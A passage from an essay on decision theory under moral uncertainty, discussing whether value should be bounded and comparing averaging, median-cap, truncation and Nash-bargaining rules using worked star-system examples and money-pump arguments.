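Another suggestion in the discussion was to halve the probability that the mugger is telling the truth whenever the threat doubles. On the linear view, this keeps the expected payoff constant as the threat grows. For someone who is sure that value has a cap somewhere, V(x)/x tends to zero, so the expected payoff under this penalty does too. In the doubling example, halving the probability only when the number of digits in the threatened amount doubles would be enough to stop the expected payoff from growing, and that is a much weaker penalty.

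### Why the axioms of expected utility require a ceiling

The best-known axioms for expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, guarantee that a utility function represents a person's preferences only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. An unbounded V is consistent with them. Axioms that also cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes usually imply that utility is bounded. Peter Fishburn proved that the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms imply this.

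The conflict comes from Savage's seventh axiom, a weak form of prospect-outcome dominance: if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is at least as good as B. Let G be the gamble from the table, and let H be the same gamble with its lowest prize raised from 2 star systems to 8. H is better than G, because it yields more half the time and the same amount otherwise. But each of H's prizes is finite, so G is better than all of them. By the seventh axiom, G is then at least as good as H, which is a contradiction. The same argument works against any unbounded utility function, but it fails against a bounded one because some of the prizes will be better than the gamble.

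A second argument, which Beckstead and Thomas trace to Kenneth Arrow in 1965, uses the axiom of continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. Let A be G, B be one star system and C be nothing. For any positive p, a chance p of playing G is at least as good as a chance p of playing a version that gives only the first N prizes. That version is worth at least N, so a chance p of playing it is worth at least pN, which is better than one star system if N is greater than 1/p. So no positive chance of G is worse than one star system, which violates continuity.

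Unbounded utility also causes trouble over infinitely many choices. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post in favour of bounded utility functions, draws on an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee about an infinite sequence of bets. In a version for the doubling example, the person starts with 512 flourishing star systems, worth 10 on V, and someone will toss a coin until it lands heads.

The first bet reduces the 512 star systems to 256 if heads comes on the first toss, but raises them to 4,096 if heads comes on the second. It has a 1/2 chance of lowering V by 1 and a 1/4 chance of raising it by 3, so it raises expected value by 1/4. The second bet reduces the 4,096 to 256 if heads comes on the second toss, but raises the 512 to 262,144 if heads comes on the third. It has a 1/4 chance of lowering V by 4 and a 1/8 chance of raising it by 9, so it raises expected value by 1/8. The bets continue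 in the same way, and each raises expected value given the ones before it. But someone who accepts them all is certain to end up with 256 star systems, half of what they started with.

With any fixed cap, only finitely many of these bets are improvements. The post's author grants that people make only finitely many choices, but would find it surprising if rationality depended on that. The author also admits they have no fully satisfying argument for bounded utility. A person could reasonably reply that they will never face an infinite sequence of bets, and that they can look at the whole sequence and refuse it.

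Gambles with infinitely many outcomes are harder to dismiss, because ordinary uncertainty may already have this structure. If someone has any credence that an action will lead to a gamble like G, the action's expected value on V is infinite. De Blanc's agents face this problem when their utility is unbounded, because they give some credence to every computable hypothesis about their environment. De Blanc says that one of his assumptions may not be plausible, but his result suggests that infinite gambles can arise outside thought experiments.

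Removing the cap also doesn't stop distant events from affecting which option is better. Russell shows this in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) by adapting a proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. Let W be the original St Petersburg game, which yields 2^n star systems with probability 1/2^n. Game X adds a coin toss, and yields 1 star system on heads and 1 less than twice W's prize on tails. Game Y uses the same toss with heads and tails swapped. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of yielding 1, a 1/4 chance of yielding 3, a 1/8 chance of yielding 7 and so on, so W stochastically dominates both.

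If what happens in a distant galaxy could never affect how options here rank, W here and W there would be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y always add up to twice W's prize, so the two combinations have the same total in every case, and neither can be better. This applies to the linear view too, so someone who accepts an unbounded average in order to ignore the ancient Egyptians still can't always ignore them.

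### Ways of avoiding the infinities

A person whose average has no cap could change their credences until their expected cap is finite. For instance, if they ended the doubling list at 2^1000, the average would have a cap of 1,001, and they would give up one flourishing star system for a chance at infinite resources only if that chance was at least about 1 in 1,000.

However, it is hard to justify stopping there. If they stopped at 2^1,000,000 instead, the threshold would be about 1 in a million, and the axioms require a ceiling but don't determine how high it should be. Anyone who sets a ceiling would also have to give up all credence in the linear view, unless its exchange rate is zero. Changing one's moral beliefs only to keep the sums from diverging is reasoning backwards.

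They could adjust the exchange rates instead. Under the ceiling rule, a person with doubling caps would give up one star system only for at least a 1 in 3 chance of infinite resources. But for someone who thinks each flourishing life matters just as much wherever the cap lies, this has the same fault as adjusting credences.

A third possibility is to weaken the axioms so that they apply only to gambles with finite expected value on V. A comment on another LessWrong post, *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, defends something like this. The commenter is comfortable with unbounded utilities as long as extremely good and bad events are unlikely enough, and notes that the permitted beliefs can still be closed under finite mixtures and under learning that a possible event has occurred. The restriction excludes fewer gambles for an average of capped theories than for the linear view.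 For instance, it allows the original St Petersburg game in the doubling example.

The drawback of restricting the gambles is that people have to be certain they will never face the excluded ones. If the expected cap is infinite, any credence at all in infinite resources breaks the restriction. People could instead keep that credence and give up continuity, but then they accept infinity obsession. Restricting the gambles seems the better way to keep an unbounded average, but it requires certainty about physics instead of certainty about ethics. The remaining option is to stop averaging over theories and use some other rule for choosing under moral uncertainty.

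A person who gets rid of every infinity may still accept extreme long shots. Take the person who spreads credence evenly over orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^40. Their average has a ceiling of about 1.1 × 10^38, so it can satisfy Savage's axioms, and no gamble has infinite value. But they should give up a flourishing star system for a 1 in 10^38 chance of infinite resources, and a guaranteed utopia around every reachable star for a 1 in 10^16 chance. The person who stopped the doubling list at 2^1000 would want a chance of at least 7% before giving up the same utopia, although their highest cap is more than 10^260 times as high.

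## Decision rules that avoid an uncapped average

Several rules for moral uncertainty don't average over theories, so an infinite expected cap need not be a problem for them. Some of these rules are still fanatical when the uncertainty is about a cap, although Baker counts it in their favour that they are not fanatical. The others are more cautious, but their caution has various drawbacks.

### Following the most credible theory

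The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory in which one has the most credence. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) defines the rule as permitting an option if a theory permits it and no other theory has more credence than that one. In the doubling example, the cap of 2 has the most credence, 1/2, so a person following the rule would keep one flourishing star system unless the chance of getting more was at least 50%.

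The rule breaks down when someone spreads their credence continuously, as in the power-law examples. Every exact cap then has a credence of zero, so all the caps tie, and the rule permits any option that is best under at least one of them. Suppose instead that the person has 1% credence in the linear view and spreads the other 99% continuously over caps between 1 and 10. The linear view is the favourite because it is the only single theory with positive credence. Under the rule, they should give up one star system for a 1 in 10^21 chance of all 10^22, although they are 99% sure that value is capped at 10 or less.

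Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives a version with finitely many theories. Ninety-eight theories, each with 1% credence, agree that option A is best and B is worst. Another theory, with 2% credence, ranks B best and A worst, so My Favourite Theory selects B.

The obvious repair is to group similar theories. One principle that Gustafsson considers treats two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. Someone who is certain that at most 10^22 star systems are within reach would then group every cap above 10^22 with the linear view. Lower caps differ on some possible choices, so each remains a separate theory with zero credence. For a person with a = 1, the group has a credence of only 10^-22, but it is still the favourite, so the person has to act on the linear view. If they group caps by order of magnitude instead, the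 favourite is the range from 1 to 10, with 90% of the credence, but the rule doesn't specify which cap in that range to use.

Gustafsson defends the rule against a similar objection about prioritarianism, whose versions differ in how much priority they give to the worse off. If these versions belong together, he argues, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and the rule can use it. If they don't, the rule may be right to put a theory with an arbitrary number in it at a disadvantage. But the arbitrariness of a cap at exactly 4,217 star systems is a reason to doubt that number, not to doubt that value levels off somewhere.

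### Acting on the median cap

A person could instead act on their median cap, m. Their value function is then min(x, m), which has a ceiling whenever their credence in the linear view is below 1/2.

With a = 1, the median cap is 2, so the break-even probability for one star system against all 10^22 is 50%, up from 1.9% under averaging. For the person who spreads credence evenly over orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^40, the median cap is 10^20 and the break-even probability is 10^-20, only about 46 times the figure under averaging.

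Two better-known rules often lead to this one, though it may look crude. The first, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be right. A chance p of all the reachable stars is better than one star system if the cap is above 1/p, so it is probably better exactly when the median cap is above 1/p. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes the second rule, which rates each option by its credence-weighted median value across theories. If the first star system is worth the same on every theory, raising the cap never lowers a gamble's value. The theory with the median cap therefore gives every gamble its median value, so following the second rule means acting on that theory. Under the ceiling rule, raising the cap never increases a gamble's value, so the same theory again gives the median values. Someone who uses the median therefore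 doesn't have to choose between these two exchange rates.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking. They prove that averaging is k-fanatical however small k is, while their median rule is not k-fanatical for any k below 1/2. They acknowledge a drawback of the median rule, that a theory with more than half the credence determines the ranking by itself, whatever the stakes.

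For caps, this means the rule's results don't depend on how high the upper half goes. Someone with 51% credence in a cap of 2 would make the same choices whether their other 49% was on a cap of 3 or on the linear view. If it is on the linear view, moving two percentage points of credence there from the cap takes them from ignoring everything beyond two star systems to having no cap. The rule also makes a person with a = 1 indifferent between two star systems and 10^22, even though they have 50% credence that the larger number is better and none that it is worse.

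As a compromise, Szabo and colleagues suggest trimming. For each option, a person discards the theories that rate it lowest, up to a total credence of k, and those that rate it highest, up to the same total, then averages the rest. With a = 1 and k = 10%, this leaves caps between about 1.1 and 10, and the break-even probability is 36%. But trimming barely helps the person whose caps go up to 10^40. Their break-even probability is still 2.2 × 10^-22 with k = 10%, and it rises only to 9 × 10^-22 with k = 45%, which discards every cap beyond the reachable universe.

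People sometimes propose a different median rule, which takes the median over outcomes instead of theories. In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) points out that someone who maximises median utility will refuse a single Pascal's mugger but accept if they face enough independent muggings, because at least one is then likely to pay off. The median cap, by contrast, stays the same however many muggers there are.

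### Ignoring the least likely caps

A third approach keeps the average but leaves out very improbable caps. In the doubling example, if the person ignores every cap with a credence below one in a million, the highest cap left is 2^19, or 524,288. If they transfer the credence in the ignored caps to this one, their average has a ceiling of 20, and they give up one star system only if the chance of getting the rest is at least 5%. Lowering the threshold to one in a billion raises the ceiling only to 30, so the exact threshold matters little here.

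For the person who spreads credence evenly from 1 to 10^40, a threshold of one in a million lowers the highest cap by less than 0.01%. Caps beyond the reachable universe have a total credence of 45%, so the caps that make this person accept long shots are too probable for the threshold to exclude. Such a threshold also doesn't exclude the linear view for someone who has 1% credence in it.

The person also has to decide what counts as an improbable cap. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes several methods, drawing on work by Kosonen. Naive discounting ignores each possibility whose own probability is below the threshold. If we describe the possibilities finely enough, every one falls below it, so with a continuous spread of caps there is nothing left to average. Tail discounting avoids this by ranking possibilities by value and ignoring the extremes whose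 combined probability is small enough. For caps, this means cutting off the tail where S(t) reaches the threshold.

Rethink Priorities lists four objections to thresholds: they ignore important possibilities, give no guidance below the threshold, make the principles of choice change abruptly at some probability, and rest on an arbitrary choice of that probability.

The first objection is less serious for caps than for ordinary risks. In the standard example, an asteroid is about to destroy humanity, and each of a billion people can fire a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone ignores chances that small, nobody fires, although they would have had a 63% chance of success if they all had. The 63% depends on the missiles' chances being independent. A cap is the same for everyone, so if a billion people ignore a cap to which they assign a credence of one in a billion,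 the chance that they are all wrong is still one in a billion.

The second objection does carry over. In the truncated doubling example, the person is indifferent between a million flourishing star systems and 10^22 of them. They could break the tie in favour of more, since having more isn't worse under any theory. But, as with any cap, they still wouldn't accept the slightest risk to the million to get the rest.

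Rethink Priorities argues that the objections lose much of their force when a small probability reflects doubt about which model of the world is true, rather than a known chance such as a run of coin tosses. Evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one tiny credence from another, so a person may have good reason to treat them all as zero. Credences about caps fit this description well, because nobody has evidence that could distinguish a credence of 10^-22 in caps beyond reach from one of 10^-12. But coarse evidence is an equally good reason to think the credence might be larger than it seems. With the first-star rule, a credence of 10^-12 in caps beyond reach is enough to make the break-even probability at most 10^-10, so rounding that credence down to zero settles the choice by conveniently assuming that there are no such caps.

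### Letting theories bargain

Unlike the rules so far, which give no influence to some theories, bargaining gives every theory some influence by treating the theories as parties negotiating over what the person does. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) develops a version based on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool for predicting agreements between people.

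Suppose a person has equal credence in a cap at 1,000 star systems and in the linear view. They are deciding how to settle all 10^22 reachable stars. They can settle any number s of them safely, with each certain to flourish. The rest go into a single gamble with a 10% chance of producing 100 star systems' worth of good per star and a 90% chance of producing nothing.

The first step is to value each plan on each theory. The capped theory values a plan with s up to 1,000 at 0.9s + 100, because the gamble has a 10% chance of raising the total to the cap. The linear view values it at s + 10 × (10^22 − s), or 10^23 − 9s.

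The second step is to choose a disagreement point, the outcome if the theories reach no agreement. Suppose that nothing flourishes in that outcome, so it is worth 0 on both theories.

The third step is to take each theory's gain over the disagreement point, raise it to the power of the person's credence in that theory, and multiply the results. The person chooses the plan with the largest product:

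(0.9s + 100)^0.5 × (10^23 − 9s)^0.5

Settling 1,000 stars safely instead of none increases the capped theory's gain tenfold and lowers the linear view's gain by less than one part in 10^19. Under the capped theory, further safe stars add no value, so the person settles 1,000 stars safely and gambles with the rest. Changing a theory's unit multiplies every plan's product of gains by the same factor, so this method needs no exchange rate between the theories.

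Under averaging with the first-star rule, the person would instead gamble with everything, because each safe star would add 0.45 to the average through the capped theory and subtract 4.5 through the linear view.

Bargaining protects the capped theory, but almost all of the universe is still used according to the linear view. Under the capped theory, one part in 10^19 of the stars is enough to reach the cap, and what happens to the rest makes no difference. The result would be the same if the person were 99% sure of the cap. That is fine if one of the two theories is right. But if the true cap is 10^20, the person has accepted a 90% chance of ending up with a thousand star systems when they could have been certain of getting enough to reach the cap.

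Including more theories reduces this problem. If the person spreads credence evenly over orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^40 and includes a theory for each cap, they settle about 6.5% of the stars safely, whereas under averaging they would again gamble with all of them. A low-cap theory is also harder to satisfy if it caps only the value of good things and counts suffering without limit, because how people live around every distant star then matters under the theory.

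The smallest share a low-cap theory would accept depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that failing to agree means a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals its credence. Lloyd describes a theory with 60% credence on which value is the square root of its share of the resources. It would accept 36% of the resources, because on that theory 36% is as good as a 60% chance of controlling them all. In the settlement example, a theory with 60% credence and a cap at 1,000 would accept 600 safe stars out of 10^22.

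Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that a theory with x% of the credence should direct x% of the person's resources. They argue that simple division isn't enough, because half of a donor's money might promote births while the other half prevents them, even though both theories rank buying bed nets above letting the two halves cancel out. They also note that some choices, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley, can't be divided. Their solution is to let representatives of the theories bargain. But if value is capped, a theory that reaches its cap at 1,000 stars doesn't need 99% of the universe, so bargaining from proportional shares would also leave nearly everything to the theories with high caps.

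To compare bargaining with the other rules, we apply the Nash product to the choice between one star system and a chance p of all 10^22. Suppose the disagreement point is again that nothing flourishes, and the person can't randomise between the options. One star system is worth 1 on every theory, so its product is 1. The gamble's product is p times the credence-weighted geometric mean of the value of 10^22 star systems on each theory, so the break-even probability is 1 divided by that mean. The truncated average below takes all credence in caps beyond the point where S(t) equals one in a million and moves it to that point.

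| Credences about the cap | Average | Median cap | Truncated average | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 1 | 1.9% | 50% | 6.8% | 37% |
| Power law, a = 1/2 | 5 × 10^-12 | 25% | 5 × 10^-7 | 14% |
| Even over magnitudes, 1 to 10^40 | 2.2 × 10^-22 | 10^-20 | 2.2 × 10^-22 | 1.1 × 10^-16 |
| 99% cap at 1, 1% linear | 10^-20 | 100% | 10^-20 | 60% |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than averaging does but isn't immune to it. In the last row, for example, the break-even probability is 60% for all the reachable stars, but it keeps falling as the prize grows. A prize of 10^300 star systems would justify accepting a chance of 1 in 1,000.

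Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also find that bargaining's recommendation depends on whether a person considers choices separately or together. In the settlement example, suppose the person makes one choice about the first 1,000 stars and another about the rest. In each case, they can either settle all the stars safely or gamble with them all. If the disagreement point is the worst available result for each theory, bargaining recommends a fair coin toss both times. This has only a one-in-four chance of producing the plan they would have chosen by considering both questions at once. This is a serious practical problem, since nobody can consider at once every choice they will ever face. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer averaging, and name fanaticism as the most plausible reason to disagree.

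### Whether someone could exploit these rules

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person asked whether a bound still causes problems if it is certain to be finite but has an infinite expected value. A respondent suggested keeping the average itself bounded or using an alternative approach, such as a moral parliament, in which delegates for each theory negotiate or vote. The respondent warned, however, that the alternatives violate the axiom of Independence and are open to money pumps.

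Independence requires that if L is better than M, then a chance p of L, with N otherwise, is better than the same chance of M, with N otherwise. A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable to a person but together are certain to leave them worse off. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that violating an axiom such as Independence is irrational.

The warning is right about My Favourite Option, and so about a parliament that simply votes. Suppose someone has equal credence in caps at 1, 10 and 100 and is choosing between three gambles:

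| Gamble | Value if cap is 1 | Value if cap is 10 | Value if cap is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% chance of 100 star systems, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| B: 60% chance of 10, otherwise nothing | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: 40% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |

C is better than A on two of the three theories, B is better than C on two, and A is better than B on two. Someone who always prefers the option more likely to be right would pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. They would end up with the gamble they started with, but with less money.

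The warning also holds for Nash bargaining. Suppose a person has equal credence in a cap at 1 and in the linear view, and the disagreement point is that nothing flourishes. One star system for certain and a 1% chance of 10,000 star systems both have a Nash product of 1. A coin toss between them has a product of about 5, because the better option on each theory has a 50% chance of being chosen. But once the coin has landed, the person again holds an option with a product of 1, and would pay for another toss. They could avoid this by resolving in advance to accept the first result, but they would then have to keep to it even when another toss looked better.

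This isn't a reason to return to an unbounded average, because someone who maximises one would pay to swap their winnings from a St Petersburg-style gamble for another play.

The warning is mistaken for the median cap and for truncated credences, as long as the person's credences stay the same. Both rules give the person one fixed, bounded value function and maximise its expected value, which satisfies Independence. In the example above, the median cap is 10, so the person ranks B above C and C above A, and this ranking has no cycle for anyone to exploit. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, finds that a money pump based on Independence is a difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities of outcomes, but someone can ignore improbable caps without doing that.

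Using the median cap causes problems when credences change. Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory also applies here and can be restated with caps. Suppose someone has equal credence in caps at 1 and 100 and is about to read a paper that will raise one of these credences to 60%. If the paper favours the low cap, they will choose between one star system for certain and an 80% chance of five. If it favours the high cap, they will choose between a 5% chance of 100 star systems and an 80% chance of five.

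The median cap will be whichever one the paper favours, so the person will choose the certain star system if the paper favours a cap of 1 and the 5% chance if it favours a cap of 100. If the cap is 1, the paper has a 60% chance of favouring it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62. If the cap is 100, the expected value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4. Choosing the 80% chance of five star systems in both cases would be worth 0.8 and 4 respectively, so the person's plan is worse on both of the theories they take seriously.

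The available options in this case oddly depend on what the paper argues, but Gustafsson also gives a more complex case without this feature. He argues that every rule that avoids comparing value between theories either has this problem or makes choices depend on options that are no longer available. Averaging with a fixed exchange rate avoids the problem, because a plan that is worse on every theory also has a lower average. Someone who uses the median could commit to the better plan before reading the paper, but would then have to ignore what they learned from it.
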